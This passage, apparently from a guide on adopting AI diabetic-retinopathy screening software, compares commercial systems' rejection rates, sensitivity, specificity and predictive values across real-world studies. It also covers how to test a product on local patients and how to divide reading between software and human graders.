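In *Artificial intelligence deployment in diabetic retinopathy*, a commentary on the study, Yuan and Lee (2022) point out that software might judge image quality more consistently than hurried staff, but that the study did not show this. They also warn that a health system may lack the specialists to see the additional patients. That seems the more serious problem, because a referral that leads to no appointment is the case in the bottom row of the worked example. Google has continued with the model despite the early difficulties and now reports that the model has supported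 more than 600,000 screenings in clinics worldwide.

### A system that rejected almost nothing

A quality check can also be too lenient, as a study in northern India found. In *Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health Settings*, Duggal, Chauhan and colleagues (2025) compared three commercial systems on photographs from a low-cost camera. A product with FDA authorisation had been dropped from the comparison early because of its low specificity. The team chose the best of the three, asked its maker to add grading of severity and macular edema, and used it in 2022 at a community health centre in Punjab.

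Staff there photographed 686 eyes of 343 patients. Human graders judged 50 of the eyes ungradable, and 21 of those had cataracts. The software rejected four of the 50 and gave a result for the other 46, including all 21 with cataracts.

The software also detected macular edema in only 9 of the 34 affected eyes (26.5%). The paper's percentages imply that the graders could read the photographs of all 34, so the disease model missed edema in usable images and a stricter quality check would not have prevented those errors. The 46 eyes with unreadable photographs have no reference grade, so nobody knows how many of their results were wrong.

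Duggal and colleagues report a sensitivity of 99.6% and a specificity of 64.7% for retinopathy of any severity, but they appear to have swapped the two figures. The software flagged 124 eyes and the graders found disease in 189, so the sensitivity cannot have been higher than about 66%. For referable disease, the counts are consistent with the reported sensitivity of 78.9%.

Software could reach 99.5% coverage, which would look like a strength on a vendor's data sheet, by accepting photographs it should reject. A buyer can check for this by running some photographs that human graders consider unreadable through the software and counting how many it accepts.

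### Which patients the software rejects

The system rejects images from older patients more often, because pupils shrink and lenses cloud with age. At the Mayo Clinic, IDx-DR could read undilated photographs from 61.9% of patients under 70 but only 31.0% of older patients, according to Seminara's *Reliable AI System for DR Screening*. Shou found that at Johns Hopkins, each additional ten years of age roughly doubled the odds of getting no result. Smoking almost tripled those odds, and type 1 diabetes raised them nearly sixfold, although the diabetes estimate is very uncertain (confidence interval 1.5 to 23).

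Small pupils seem to account for many of the rejected images. Among the 141 patients whose pupils Hunfeld and colleagues measured, the software could grade only 32% of those with pupils under 3 mm wide. People with diabetes have eyes that are harder than average to photograph, because the disease can itself make pupils small. *Imaging Modalities Employed in Diabetic Retinopathy Screening* explains that diabetes can damage the nerves that widen the pupils, and that this damage can also make some dilating drops less effective.

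Rejected patients are also more likely to have the disease. In the larger Karlsburg study, 23% of the patients without an IDx-DR result had more than mild DR, compared with 16% of those with one. In the smaller study, staff could not get a full set of photographs from 37% of the patients with severe retinopathy in the left eye, and rates were similar among patients who had previously had laser treatment. A clinic that waits a year to repeat a rejected exam is delaying care for a group with more disease than the patients it cleared.

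Some of the variation comes from the person taking the photographs. One Karlsburg nurse failed to get photographs from 15.8% of 474 patients and another from 3.3% of 212, though their patients may not have been equally difficult. A medical student's rejection rate fell from 46.9% on the first day to zero on the fourth, but was 18.8% after a break of more than six months. The student photographed only 86 patients, so the daily rates are rough, but they suggest that staff who rarely use the camera will need refresher training.

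Rejection rates also vary between settings, so a clinic should not assume that another clinic's rate will apply to it. A 2024 programme in Nantong, China, tested people with an average age of 67, who ought to be hard to photograph. *Ocular Factors Affecting AI Diagnosis in Diabetic Retinopathy Screening for Resource-Limited Regions* reports that 5.4% of patients did not complete the photographs and that poor quality ruled out only 3.0% of the remaining eyes. Differences in cameras, staff and quality thresholds make it impossible to say why this rejection rate was so much lower than in Karlsburg.

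### What to do with a rejected photograph

Retaking the photograph is the quickest response to a rejected image. The Karlsburg student took a full set of four in two to four minutes. A retake can fix a blink, poor aim or too much light in the room, but it will not help when the patient has a dense cataract.

Better conditions can prevent many rejections. In Punjab, bright rooms and power problems initially made 26% of the images ungradable. The team sealed the windows of one room, had patients sit in the dark for at least two minutes so their pupils would widen naturally, and fixed the seating and equipment. The share of ungradable images fell to between 4% and 7%. Blackout blinds cost much less than a specialist appointment, so a dark room is probably the first thing to try.

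If retakes fail, dilating drops help most patients. In *Diabetic Retinopathy Telemedicine Outcomes With Artificial Intelligence-Based Image Analysis* (2022), Mehra and colleagues reviewed 1,052 consecutive primary care patients at the Mayo Clinic. IDx-DR could read the undilated photographs of 580 patients (55.1%). Staff gave drops to 440 of the other 472, and 385 of those then had readable photographs, which raised the total share of patients with readable photographs to 91.7%. Drops also help when people read the photographs. In a Sri Lankan study summarised in *Examining the Role of Telemedicine in Diabetic Retinopathy*, they cut the share of ungradable handheld-camera images from 43.4% to 12.8%.

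The drops take time to work, can be uncomfortable and leave patients unable to drive for a while. In one study cited in *Imaging Modalities*, 9.4% of people declined screening because of the wait and the possible discomfort. In rare cases, the drops can trigger acute glaucoma, a sudden and dangerous rise in eye pressure. Hunfeld and colleagues cite a Dutch study in which this happened to two of 6,760 people. A clinic needs to know where it would send such a patient. The American Academy of Ophthalmology (2023) asks whether primary care offices will be comfortable giving the drops at all. That may be the main obstacle, since most of the other drawbacks are modest.

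Johns Hopkins proposed giving the drops before the first photograph to the patients most likely to need them. Shou built a model that predicts rejection from age, type 1 diabetes, smoking, race, sex and high blood pressure. When it compares a patient whose photographs failed with one whose photographs worked, it assigns the higher risk to the first about 76% of the time. Using it would spare some patients a failed attempt, but others would get drops they didn't need. A clinic could get part of the benefit from an age cut-off alone, given the Mayo figures for patients over 70.

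Having a person read the rejected photographs spares the patient a journey, but it takes up a grader's time, and the patient usually leaves without an answer. It helps more when the software is stricter. In Karlsburg, ophthalmologists could read only about one in six of the photographs that IDx-DR rejected, so without dilating drops, most of those patients would still have had no result. In Thailand, where nurses believed that many rejected eyes were plainly healthy, specialists may have been able to read more of the photographs.

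Mayo had a person read every image, including those the software had accepted. Compared with these readings, IDx-DR missed no patients with the disease and had a specificity of 89.2%. Only about 38 patients had the disease, so the true sensitivity could be as low as 91%. The human readers also saw only the same photographs as the software, so this was an easier test than the IDx-DR trial.

The last option is to refer the patient to a specialist without a result, as IDx-DR's label advises when dilating drops don't produce a usable image. This is the right choice for someone with a cataract, who may need treatment anyway, but as a first response it creates many unnecessary appointments. In one US primary care programme where clinicians read the photographs remotely, 54.9% of referrals were for patients whose photographs were unreadable in at least one eye, according to *A 15 month experience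 with a primary care-based telemedicine screening program*.

Dilating drops would prevent many of the referrals caused by ungradable images. *Diagnostic test accuracy of diabetic retinopathy screening by physician graders* counted every ungradable image as a referral and compared results with and without dilation. One grader's specificity was 70.4% without dilation and 89.2% with it, while sensitivity hardly changed.

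Referral also works only if the patient goes. Duggal and colleagues tried to telephone the 64 patients whom the Punjab programme had referred, and reached 28. Nine of the 28 had followed the advice, but five of those nine had gone to places with no eye care. Eleven gave the harvest season as their reason for not going. If only 14% of rejected patients got an examination, the programme in the worked example would reach 63% of the disease.

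A clinic can limit the effect of poor attendance by reducing the number of patients it needs to refer. Suppose the programme in the example adds drops and gets usable images from 82% of the patients it first rejected, which is Mayo's rate when patients who never got drops count as failures. If diseased eyes respond as well as healthy ones, which is optimistic, and 36% of the remaining patients get an examination, the programme would reach about 91% of the disease instead of 71%. It would also have 36 patients to refer instead of 200, few enough for a receptionist to book each appointment before the patient leaves.

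## Checking accuracy on the clinic's own patients

In its US trial, IDx-DR raised a false alarm for about 9% of the people without referable disease. Grzybowski, Brona and colleagues (2024), in *Diagnostic Accuracy of Automated Diabetic Retinopathy Image Assessment Software*, found a rate of 31% in diabetes clinics in Poznan, Poland. A clinic about to buy the software cannot predict its own false-alarm rate from these two figures. It needs to know why they differ, and it may need to test the software on its own patients.

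### Why the same software gets different results

The table compares six sets of results for IDx-DR. The Polish pilot results come from Grzybowski and Brona (2021), in *Analysis and Comparison of Two Artificial Intelligence Diabetic Retinopathy Screening Algorithms*. The figures for Messidor-2, a public set of retinal photographs, come from *Artificial Intelligence (AI) for Early Diagnosis of Retinal Diseases*.

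| Setting | How researchers decided who had disease | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| US trial | Wider stereo photographs, plus OCT | 87.2% | 90.7% |
| Mayo Clinic, US | People read the same photographs | 100% | 89.2% |
| Messidor-2 | Experts graded the same photographs | 96.8% | 87% |
| Karlsburg, Germany | An eye doctor examined each patient | 90% | 83% |
| Poland, 758 patients | Three graders read the same photographs | 99.3% | 69.0% |
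| Poland, pilot of 170 | One clinician read the photographs | 93.3% | 95.5% |

All six defined disease in roughly the same way, as moderate retinopathy or worse, or macular edema, so differing definitions explain little of the spread in this table. Definitions matter much more when they differ between studies. In the larger Polish study, IDx-DR's specificity was 44% when any retinopathy counted as disease, 69% for referable disease and 83% for disease that threatened sight. That 39-point range, from the same patients and photographs, is wider than the range of the table's whole specificity column. Pooled averages can hide the effect of differing definitions. AJMC (2023) reports that a systematic review of real-world studies accepted each study's own definition of referable disease, and that every study had an unclear or high risk of bias.

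The software's sensitivity tends to look higher when it is measured against graders who see only the same photographs, as the US trial suggested. RetCAD's results fit this pattern, with a sensitivity of 89% against the graders' readings in Poland and 70% against the eye doctor's examinations in Karlsburg. The Karlsburg patients were also in hospital, so the difference in reference standard may not explain the whole gap.

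The low specificity in the Polish study is harder to explain. The graders often disagreed. Their kappa, a measure that is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.44 in one group and 0.54 in the other, so some of the false alarms may have been disease that the majority of graders missed. The European version of IDx-DR may also flag patients at a lower score than the American one. In Karlsburg, too, the European version overestimated disease far more often than it underestimated it. But the Polish paper has a placeholder where the version number should be, so readers can't check this explanation.

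The pilot's much higher specificity probably reflects the selection of 60 patients with disease and 110 without. A sample chosen this way tends to contain fewer of the borderline eyes on which both software and people make mistakes.

Pupil-dilating drops and staff training also affect accuracy. *Multicenter, Head-to-Head, Real-World Validation Study* (Lee, Yanagihara and colleagues, 2021) tested seven systems on photographs from two US veterans' hospitals that used the same camera model. Atlanta dilated every patient's pupils, trained its technicians extensively and retook poor photographs, while Seattle did not routinely use drops. Human graders could not read 2.5% of Atlanta's exams and 16.2% of Seattle's. When a system cleared a patient, it was right 91–98% of the time in Atlanta and 78–91% of the time in Seattle.

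Lee and colleagues also point to prevalence, which they give as 14.8% in Atlanta and 30.0% in Seattle, but those figures count ungradable exams as disease. Retinopathy was about equally common in the two cities, at 12.3% and 13.7% of exams, so most of the gap comes from photographs too poor to grade.

The last cause is the threshold for calling a result positive, which clinics often cannot change. Vassallo, Delfino and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Triage for Diabetic Retinopathy Integrated into Routine Diabetes Care*, tested an Italian product, DAIRET, that shows users only "suspected" or "not suspected". The maker fixes the threshold and does not reveal the score behind the result. A clinic with such a product can only accept or reject the maker's balance between missed cases and false alarms.

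### How prevalence changes a positive result

Predictive values also depend on prevalence, and a short formula gives the size of the effect. Let S be the sensitivity, C the specificity and P the prevalence. Among everyone screened, a share S × P have the disease and test positive. People without the disease make up 1 − P, and the software wrongly flags a share 1 − C of them. The positive predictive value is the correct flags divided by all flags:

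S × P ÷ [S × P + (1 − C) × (1 − P)]

With the US trial's figures of 87.2% and 90.7%, 1,000 patients would on average produce these results:

| Prevalence | Correct flags | False alarms | Missed cases | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24% | 209 | 71 | 31 | 75% |
| 5% | 44 | 88 | 6 | 33% |
| 1% | 9 | 92 | 1 | 9% |

Below a prevalence of about 10%, most of the patients this test refers do not have referable disease. Better specificity would raise the share who do far more than better sensitivity would. At 5% prevalence, halving the false alarms would raise that share from 33% to 50%, while finding every case would raise it only to 36%.

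Kanagasingam, Xiao and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence–Based Grading of Diabetic Retinopathy in Primary Care*, describe a six-month trial of their own system at a practice with four doctors in Midland, Western Australia. The software flagged 17 of 193 patients, but an ophthalmologist who read every image found that only two patients needed a referral, a positive predictive value of 12%. Six of the 15 false alarms came from drusen, pale deposits that can look like the exudates of diabetic retinopathy. Others came from a dirty lens, uneven light or the natural sheen of the retina.

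The software's specificity was about the same at the practice (92%) as in an earlier test on stored images (93%). But about a third of the images in such databases showed disease, compared with 1% of the patients in Midland. If a third of the Midland patients had been ill and the software had found them all, the same specificity would have given a predictive value of about 86%. Two cases are also far too few to estimate sensitivity, because software that finds both could have a true sensitivity as low as 16%.

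Vendors often quote the negative predictive value, which is nearly always high when disease is rare. At a prevalence of 1%, a program that cleared every patient would have a negative predictive value of 99%.

A screening system can have a good predictive value even when few patients have the disease, if its specificity is high enough. In *Real-world validation of an AI-based non-mydriatic fundus camera*, Sam, Rizwan and colleagues (2026) tested software from the Indian company Remidio on 1,198 hospital outpatients in Liberia, of whom 0.9% had referable disease. The software flagged 14 people, and 10 of them had referable disease, a predictive value of 71%. Its specificity was 99.7%. At 90.7%, the same group would have had about 110 false alarms instead of four. However, the patients' average age was 43 and only 52 had known diabetes, so most had healthy eyes that were easy to clear, and a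 diabetes clinic should not expect the same specificity.

### Three comparisons on the same photographs

Because separate studies differ in so many ways, three research teams have run several commercial systems on identical photographs.

The veterans study was the first of the three and used photographs taken of 23,724 people between 2006 and 2018. The seven systems had sensitivities from 51% to 86% and specificities from 60% to 84% when compared with the hospitals' original grades. The sensitivities were low partly because the veterans' hospitals refer patients with any retinopathy, even a single tiny bulge in a blood vessel, and 72% of the retinopathy was mild. The makers knew about this referral rule in advance and could adjust their software.

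Lee and colleagues tested seven systems and had specialists regrade 735 exams. One system missed about a quarter of the cases of proliferative retinopathy, the most advanced stage, in which fragile new vessels grow. The hospitals' own graders missed none of these cases in readable photographs. Three of the systems did about as well as those graders at finding moderate or worse disease. The companies took part on condition that the paper not reveal which system was which, so clinics cannot use the results to choose one. The paper does not identify even the results of the one system with FDA authorisation, which must have been EyeArt given the list of participants.

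*Automated retinal image analysis systems to triage for grading of diabetic retinopathy* (Rudnicka, Shakespeare and colleagues, 2025) names the eight products it tested on 201,438 screening visits in north-east London from 2021 and 2022. The makers had not used these photographs for training and did not see the human grades.

| System | Sensitivity for referable DR | People with no retinopathy flagged | All visits flagged | Positive predictive value |
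|---|---|---|---|---|
| NEC | 98.7% | 61.4% | 74% | 17% |
| EyeArt | 98.2% | 26.4% | 49% | 26% |
| EyeCheckup AI | 95.8% | 50.6% | 65% | 19% |
| OphtAI | 89.8% | 13.2% | 34% | 34% |
| DRISTi | 87.2% | 38.9% | 50% | 22% |
| Remidio | 87.0% | 8.6% | 28% | 39% |
| MONA | 84.2% | 4.3% | 23% | 47% |
| Retmarker | 83.7% | 18.2% | 33% | 33% |

NEC's sensitivity is less impressive because its software flagged three-quarters of all visits. England expects its human graders to exceed 85% sensitivity and 80% specificity for referable disease. At the settings in the table, only Remidio would meet both thresholds, with a specificity of 80.9%.

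That comparison makes the software look worse than it should, for two reasons. First, the study tested it for sorting, where every positive goes to a human grader, so a false alarm adds a few minutes of reading rather than a hospital appointment. Second, English graders call level 35 on the ETDRS scale mild, while the US trials counted it as more than mild, so some patients that a system built for the US cut-off correctly flags count as false alarms in London. Neither reason explains why several systems flagged so many people with no retinopathy at all. A clinic that refers every positive straight to a specialist could not use software that did this.

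Most of the cases the eight systems missed were mild retinopathy with signs of disease at the macula, and every system found at least 95.8% of proliferative disease. Among 18,887 visits by patients with referable disease and good eyesight, each system cleared only 5 to 24 that had led to an urgent referral.

Rudnicka and colleagues conclude that the systems performed equitably across ethnic groups. This holds for moderate and worse retinopathy, but for referable disease as a whole, some gaps are large enough to matter to a buyer. DRISTi's sensitivity was 91.0% in White patients and 83.9% in Black patients, and Retmarker's was 87.6% and 80.3%. EyeArt's sensitivity was almost the same in both groups, but its false alarm rate was 48% in Black patients and 36% in White patients. Age made a bigger difference for some products. MONA found 90% of referable disease in patients under 30 and 76% in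 those 75 or over. Human graders also did worse with older patients.

DAIRET, the Italian system, is a version of Retmarker, so comparing their results shows how much the setting can change one product's performance. Specificity for referable disease was about 75% in London and 76% in the Italian hospital. The positive predictive value was 33% in London, where roughly one visit in eight involved referable disease, and 9% in Italy, where 2.4% of patients had it. Sensitivity was 84% in London and 100% in Italy, but the Italian study had only 25 referable cases and did not count macular disease, which accounted for most of Retmarker's misses in London.

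The most recent comparison covers 689 people with diabetes in the Kilimanjaro region of Tanzania, 55% of whom had referable disease. The International Centre for Eye Health's *Comparing AI Models for Diabetic Retinopathy Detection* (2026) gives these results:

| System | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Medios AI (Remidio) | 93.7% | 70.3% |
| SELENA+ | 91.8% | 72.9% |
| MONA | 89.5% | 76.8% |
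| OphtAI | 83.9% | 79.0% |

Three of the systems found all 93 cases of proliferative disease, and SELENA+ missed one. Across the systems, fewer misses came with more false alarms, so none was better on both measures. The study was also too small to show which system was best.

Remidio, MONA and OphtAI were also tested in London. Of the three, OphtAI had the highest sensitivity there, whether or not the count included ungradable exams, and the lowest in Tanzania. The versions and thresholds may have differed between the two tests. Still, a clinic in Tanzania that chose among the three by their London sensitivity would have picked the one that missed the most disease locally.

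Most companies did not join these comparisons. Lee and colleagues invited 23 companies to the veterans study, and five took part. In the London study, eight of 25 took part. The Tanzanian team began with 26 systems and ended with four, partly because some developers declined or never replied. Digital Diagnostics, the maker of IDx-DR, and Google were invited to both the veterans and London studies and joined neither. AEYE Health did not join the veterans study, and iHealthScreen did not join the London one. Of the four companies with FDA authorisation, only Eyenuk took part in any of the three studies.

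Companies may have refused because of the work involved, but Rudnicka and colleagues suspect that some feared poor results. If so, the products without published comparisons may be worse than those in the tables. Researchers can sometimes test a product even if the company refuses. The Polish team could test IDx-DR because a local screening programme was already paying for it.

### Disease that nobody looks for

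A clinic that sends only flagged patients to a specialist cannot measure its software's sensitivity. In the 5% row of the prevalence table, the specialist sees 132 patients and finds disease in 44. Another six patients have the disease but test negative, so the specialist never examines them. If the clinic calculates sensitivity from only the patients who were examined, it gets 44 out of 44, or 100%. Statisticians call this error verification bias. It occurs when whether a patient's true condition is checked depends on the test result.

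*The diagnostic accuracy of AI-assisted diabetic retinopathy screening in primary care* (Krogh, Ørskov and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which staff at ten Danish general practices screened 220 patients with RetinaLyze software, then offered all of them a specialist exam whatever the result. Among the 183 who came, specialists found retinopathy in eyes shown in 19 of the practices' photographs. The software had flagged 14 of the 19, a sensitivity of 74%. If the team had examined only the flagged patients, the other five would not have been counted and sensitivity would have appeared to be 100%. Three of the five apparently showed moderate disease.

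When a study has few cases of disease, even a few unchecked negatives can change its sensitivity estimate. Vassallo and colleagues had an ophthalmologist grade the images without seeing the software's output, but 15 patients whom the software had cleared lacked a complete report. If one of them had referable disease, the sensitivity would fall from 100% to 96%. If all 15 did, which is very unlikely, it would fall to 62.5%. The paper includes this recalculation, and a buyer should ask for one whenever patients are missing from the reference grades.

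Large studies can have a milder form of the same problem. In London, a senior grader rechecked every exam in which the first grader saw retinopathy but only 10% of those in which the first grader saw none. If the first grader missed disease, the study could therefore count a correct flag from the software as a false alarm, or count the software's own miss as a correct result.

Checking a random sample of the negatives removes the bias if the clinic weights the results properly. With a 10% sample, each missed case found stands for about ten. In the example, finding one would put the estimated sensitivity at 44 out of 54, or 81%. A clinic that forgot the weighting would calculate 44 out of 45, or 98%. Even with weighting, the estimate is very rough. If there were six missed cases among 868 cleared patients, a 10% sample would include none of them about half the time, so it is safer to check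 everyone before launch.

### A test before launch

*Independent and openly reported head-to-head comparative validation studies of AI medical devices* (Cleland, Tufail and colleagues, 2025) describes a method for national programmes. The programme defines the intended use, finds authorised products that fit it, sets the pass mark, and then tests the products on representative images that are new to the software. A clinic can run a smaller version, during which patients keep their usual eye exams and nobody acts on the software's results.

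1. Write down what counts as disease. State the severity cut-off, whether macular edema counts and how to treat rejected exams. Use the cut-off at which local specialists actually want a referral.
2. Take consecutive patients who meet the product's intended use. The clinic's own staff should photograph them with the camera and the policy on drops that they will use after launch. Keep every patient in the count, including those whose photographs fail.
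3. Have two trained graders read every patient's images without seeing the software's output or each other's grades, and let a retina specialist settle disagreements. Add OCT or a dilated examination if possible, especially for patients whose photographs nobody can read.
4. Keep going until there are enough people with the disease, not just enough people.
5. Compare results by age and by the main ethnic groups in the clinic, along with the share of exams the software rejects in each.
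6. Set the acceptance limits, and what will happen if the software fails them, before anyone sees a result.
7. Record the software version and camera, since the results apply only to that combination.

The fourth step is the hardest. The number of diseased patients needed to estimate sensitivity is roughly 1.96² × S × (1 − S) ÷ L², where S is the expected sensitivity and L is the acceptable margin of error. For an expected sensitivity of 90%, that means 35 cases for a margin of ten percentage points and 139 for a margin of five. The number of patients to screen depends on the prevalence:

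| Prevalence | Patients for a margin of 10 points | Patients for a margin of 5 points |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 175 | 695 |
| 10% | 350 | 1,390 |
| 5% | 700 | 2,780 |
| 1% | 3,500 | 13,900 |

Sam and colleagues planned for 139 cases in Liberia, assuming a prevalence of 10%. That would have been about right for people with known diabetes, but they recruited general outpatients, most of whom did not have diabetes, and found 11 cases. The software caught 10 of them, and the confidence interval for its sensitivity is 59% to 100%.

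A small test can still be useful. *A Real-World Comparison of Three Deep Learning Systems for Diabetic Retinopathy* (2025) compared Google's system, RetCAD and SELENA+ on 188 photographs of 94 people in the remote Pilbara region of Western Australia, most of them First Nations Australians. It aimed for a margin of error of ten percentage points. None of the three products had been in the London test, and the makers of RetCAD and SELENA+ had no published results for First Nations people. SELENA+ rejected almost 13% of the photographs, though ophthalmologists could read about half of those. Its specificity was 81%, compared with 95% for Google's system and 97% for RetCAD. A false alarm can mean a very long journey in the Pilbara, so these differences are enough to base a choice on. The sensitivities were all above 90%, but the estimates were too imprecise to distinguish the products.

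At most clinics, a local test will probably show fairly quickly how many exams the software rejects and how many healthy patients it flags, because healthy patients are plentiful. It will rarely include enough cases of disease to measure misses well, let alone for each ethnic group. Rudnicka and colleagues needed 200,000 visits to compare the detection of proliferative disease across three groups. A small clinic can monitor its own rejection rates and, if its product is among the eight they tested, use their subgroup figures.

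The acceptance limits should allow for this uncertainty. Suppose a clinic wants to be reasonably sure that sensitivity is above 85%, the English standard for human graders. With 139 cases, the software has to flag at least 127 for the lower end of the 95% confidence interval to exceed 85%. Software with a true sensitivity of 90% would fail this test about two times in three. The clinic could collect more cases, or accept a lower bound of 80% and add a separate rule that any missed proliferative disease stops the launch until a specialist has reviewed the images.

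A clinic should set its limit on false alarms according to how many specialist appointments are available. A clinic that screens 1,000 patients a year at 5% prevalence, with the accuracy found in the US trial, will refer about 132 to a specialist, plus those whose exams the software rejects. If the local eye department can see only 80, the software fails this test regardless of its sensitivity.

Clinics with few cases can pool their patients with those of neighbouring clinics that use the same camera, or add stored photographs of known disease. Many of the added cases should be near the referral cut-off, because a set made up mostly of advanced disease will make the sensitivity look better than it is. The added cases should be used only to calculate sensitivity, since they would distort the predictive values. A clinic that still cannot find enough cases can start using the software while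 a person reads the images of patients it clears, and count the misses as they are found.

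## Choosing which results stand without a human check

A clinic that has tested its software still has to decide whether a person should check any of the results before patients act on them. Checking takes time, so patients may have to wait. It can also do harm, because the person checking sometimes wrongly overrules the software.

### Four ways to divide the work

The table lists the main options. It assumes that if the software rejects a patient's photographs, the patient sees a specialist unless a human reader can give a result.

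| What people read | A healthy patient gets a positive result | A patient with disease gets a negative result | The software rejects the photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | A specialist examines the patient and corrects the error | Nobody looks again until the next screen | The patient sees a specialist |
| Positives | The reader can cancel the referral | Nobody looks again until the next screen | The patient sees a specialist |
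| Positives and rejected photographs | The reader can cancel the referral | Nobody looks again until the next screen | The reader gives a result if possible |
| Everything | The reader can cancel the referral | The reader can catch the error | The reader gives a result if possible |

Having a person check positive results mainly prevents wasted appointments, because a specialist would have corrected the false positives anyway. Patients whose disease the software missed benefit only if someone checks the negative results. A person checking positives can also cause more missed cases by cancelling a correct referral.

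### What referral-only authority does

All the US systems are limited to referring patients or sending them for routine re-screening. A specialist examines the eye before any treatment, so a false alarm normally causes nothing worse than an unneeded visit.

Missed disease has no such cap, because the error lasts until a later screen finds it. The programme sets the date of that screen. In England, patients wait 12 months for their next screen after one negative result but 24 months after two in a row, according to the UK National Screening Committee's *Automated grading in the Diabetic Eye Screening Programme* (2026).

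England set those intervals for human graders. Two negative results from the same software may be weaker evidence than two from different people, since the software could miss the same lesion twice. A programme that switches to software could keep everyone on yearly screening until it has data on how often this happens.

The cap on harm from false alarms also applies only to the individual patient. Many unneeded visits can fill a specialist's calendar and delay treatment for patients who need it. At Stanford, patients who saw a retina specialist after an IDx-DR exam waited a median of 53 days, which may be too long for someone with severe disease.

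### The Stanford study

*AI-Human Hybrid Workflow Enhances Teleophthalmology for the Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy* (Dow, Khan and colleagues, 2023) describes a Stanford programme at five primary care sites and two endocrinology clinics in the San Francisco Bay Area. Retina specialists read the photographs remotely for 18 months. The IDx-DR software then took over for 12 months, with the same camera model and largely the same staff. Neither phase used dilating drops, though patients sat in a dark room for two minutes before being photographed.

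In the human phase, specialists found more than mild DR in 5.6% of the exams they could read. IDx-DR flagged 19.0% of the exams it could read, and the increase began in its first month. To see which was more accurate, the researchers compared both with in-person examinations by a retina specialist, using a consensus reading of photographs from the software phase as the human result.

| | IDx-DR alone | Specialists reading remotely | IDx-DR, with a specialist rereading positives |
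|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity (95% interval) | 95.5% (86.7–100%) | 69.5% (50.7–88.3%) | 95.5% (86.7–100%) |
| Specificity (95% interval) | 60.3% (47.7–72.9%) | 96.9% (93.5–100%) | 98.2% (94.6–100%) |
| Exams with a result | About 63% | 93.1% | About 63% |
| Patients examined in person | 80 | 122 | 80 |

These figures come from very few patients with disease. The percentages imply that IDx-DR flagged 21 of 22 and the specialists 16 of 23. The two groups of patients overlapped but were not identical, so this was not quite a direct comparison.

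The specificity of 60.3% probably makes the software look much worse than it was. IDx-DR flagged about 147 patients and cleared about 629. Because flagged patients were referred, 44 of them (30%) had an in-person examination, compared with 36 of the cleared patients (6%). False alarms were therefore heavily over-represented among the examined patients. If those patients were typical of their groups, the specificity among everyone with a result would be about 89%, close to the figure in the US trial. The same correction lowers the sensitivity to about 80%, although that estimate depends on a single missed case. Dow and colleagues acknowledge that the examined patients may have been a biased sample.

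The larger problem was that IDx-DR gave no result for 446 of the 1,222 exams. The clinics referred those patients along with the 147 or so who tested positive, nearly half of everyone screened. Three-quarters of these referrals were made only because the software gave no result. In the human phase, roughly 14% of exams were positive or unreadable.

The counts give a rough idea of what each kind of human reading would have achieved:

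| What people read | Exams read by a person | Patients referred |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 593 (49%) |
| Positives | 147 | About 520 (43%) |
| Positives and rejected photographs | 593 | About 130–170 (10–14%), plus anyone whose rejected photographs showed disease |

If specialists had read only the positive results, referrals for suspected disease would have halved, but 446 patients would still have been referred because of poor photographs. A single specialist could read 88% of the rejected exams, and a consensus of three specialists considered 78% readable. The Karlsburg ophthalmologists could read only about one in six, so a clinic should test specialist reading on its own rejected photographs before paying for it. More staff training also helped at Stanford, where the software gave a result for over 70% of exams in the second year.

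Neither the software nor the specialist could read the exams of some eyes. When specialists examined 36 such eyes in person, a dense cataract blocked the view in one, and three of the other 35 had more than mild diabetic retinopathy.

### When the reader is wrong

In the Stanford simulation, one experienced specialist reread the positives, cancelled 22 of the 23 false alarms and kept all 21 correct referrals. The result looks almost too good, and no patient's care depended on the specialist's decision. The article also describes five patients in whom both IDx-DR and the in-person examination found disease but the specialists' consensus did not. If the consensus had decided, only 16 of the 22 patients with disease would have been referred, a sensitivity of 73%. The article reports that the consensus and the single reader differed in only two of the 80 cases, which is hard to reconcile with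 the single reader keeping all five of those referrals.

Many of the eyes on which the software and the in-person examination disagreed were borderline. Human readings of the same eye agreed well when the software and the examination agreed (kappa 0.71), but barely better than chance when they disagreed (kappa 0.06). In two apparent false alarms, a closer look at the images showed a small haemorrhage that the earlier human readings had not recorded. A reader who cancels a referral that looks like a false alarm may be removing a correct result.

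If people read only the positive results, the programme's sensitivity is the software's sensitivity multiplied by the share of its correct referrals that the reader upholds. With the US trial's sensitivity of 87.2% and a reader who upholds 90% of correct referrals, the programme's sensitivity falls to 78%.

If people read everything and have the final say, they can also recover a share H of the disease that the software missed, and sensitivity becomes

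S × K + (1 − S) × H

If the reader finds half of the cases the software missed, sensitivity is 85%, still slightly below the software alone. Letting readers add referrals but not cancel them would raise it to 94%, though every false alarm would remain. A programme could also require two people to agree before cancelling a referral.

A programme in Navarre, in northern Spain, shows how much the choice of reader can matter. Four GPs with special training read retinal photographs for the University Hospital of Navarre and pass suspicious or unreadable ones to an ophthalmologist. In July 2020 the hospital gave them NaIA-RD, software built by the region's health technology service. The GPs see its recommendation before they look at the photographs, but make the decision themselves. *Improving diabetic retinopathy screening using Artificial Intelligence* (Pinto, Olazarán and colleagues, 2024) reports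 on the 22,962 screenings that followed.

| GP | Screenings | Recommended referrals that the GP made | Patients the GP referred | Patients whom the ophthalmologist called in for an eye exam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,543 | 23% | 6.3% | 3.8% |
| 2 | 6,902 | 61% | 16.7% | 8.8% |
| 3 | 5,089 | 87% | 29.2% | 13.3% |
| 4 | 428 | 29% | 11.7% | 6.1% |

The programme distributed exams at random, so the differences probably come mostly from the GPs. If GP 1's patients had gone on to an in-person exam as often as GP 3's, there would have been about 1,000 more such exams.

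An ophthalmologist then reviewed 328 exams from 2020 and 2021 that NaIA-RD had recommended for referral but the GPs had graded as mild, and judged 306 of them (93%) referable. This suggests that the human check often removed referrals that patients needed. It does not give the GPs' overall error rate, because the sample included only these disagreements, from a period with unusually many poor photographs.

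The software still seems to have helped. Between 2018–19 and 2022–23, the share of patients called in for an eye exam rose from 3.1% to 4.7%, while GPs referred 13% fewer patients. Other changes over those years, including the pandemic, may have contributed.

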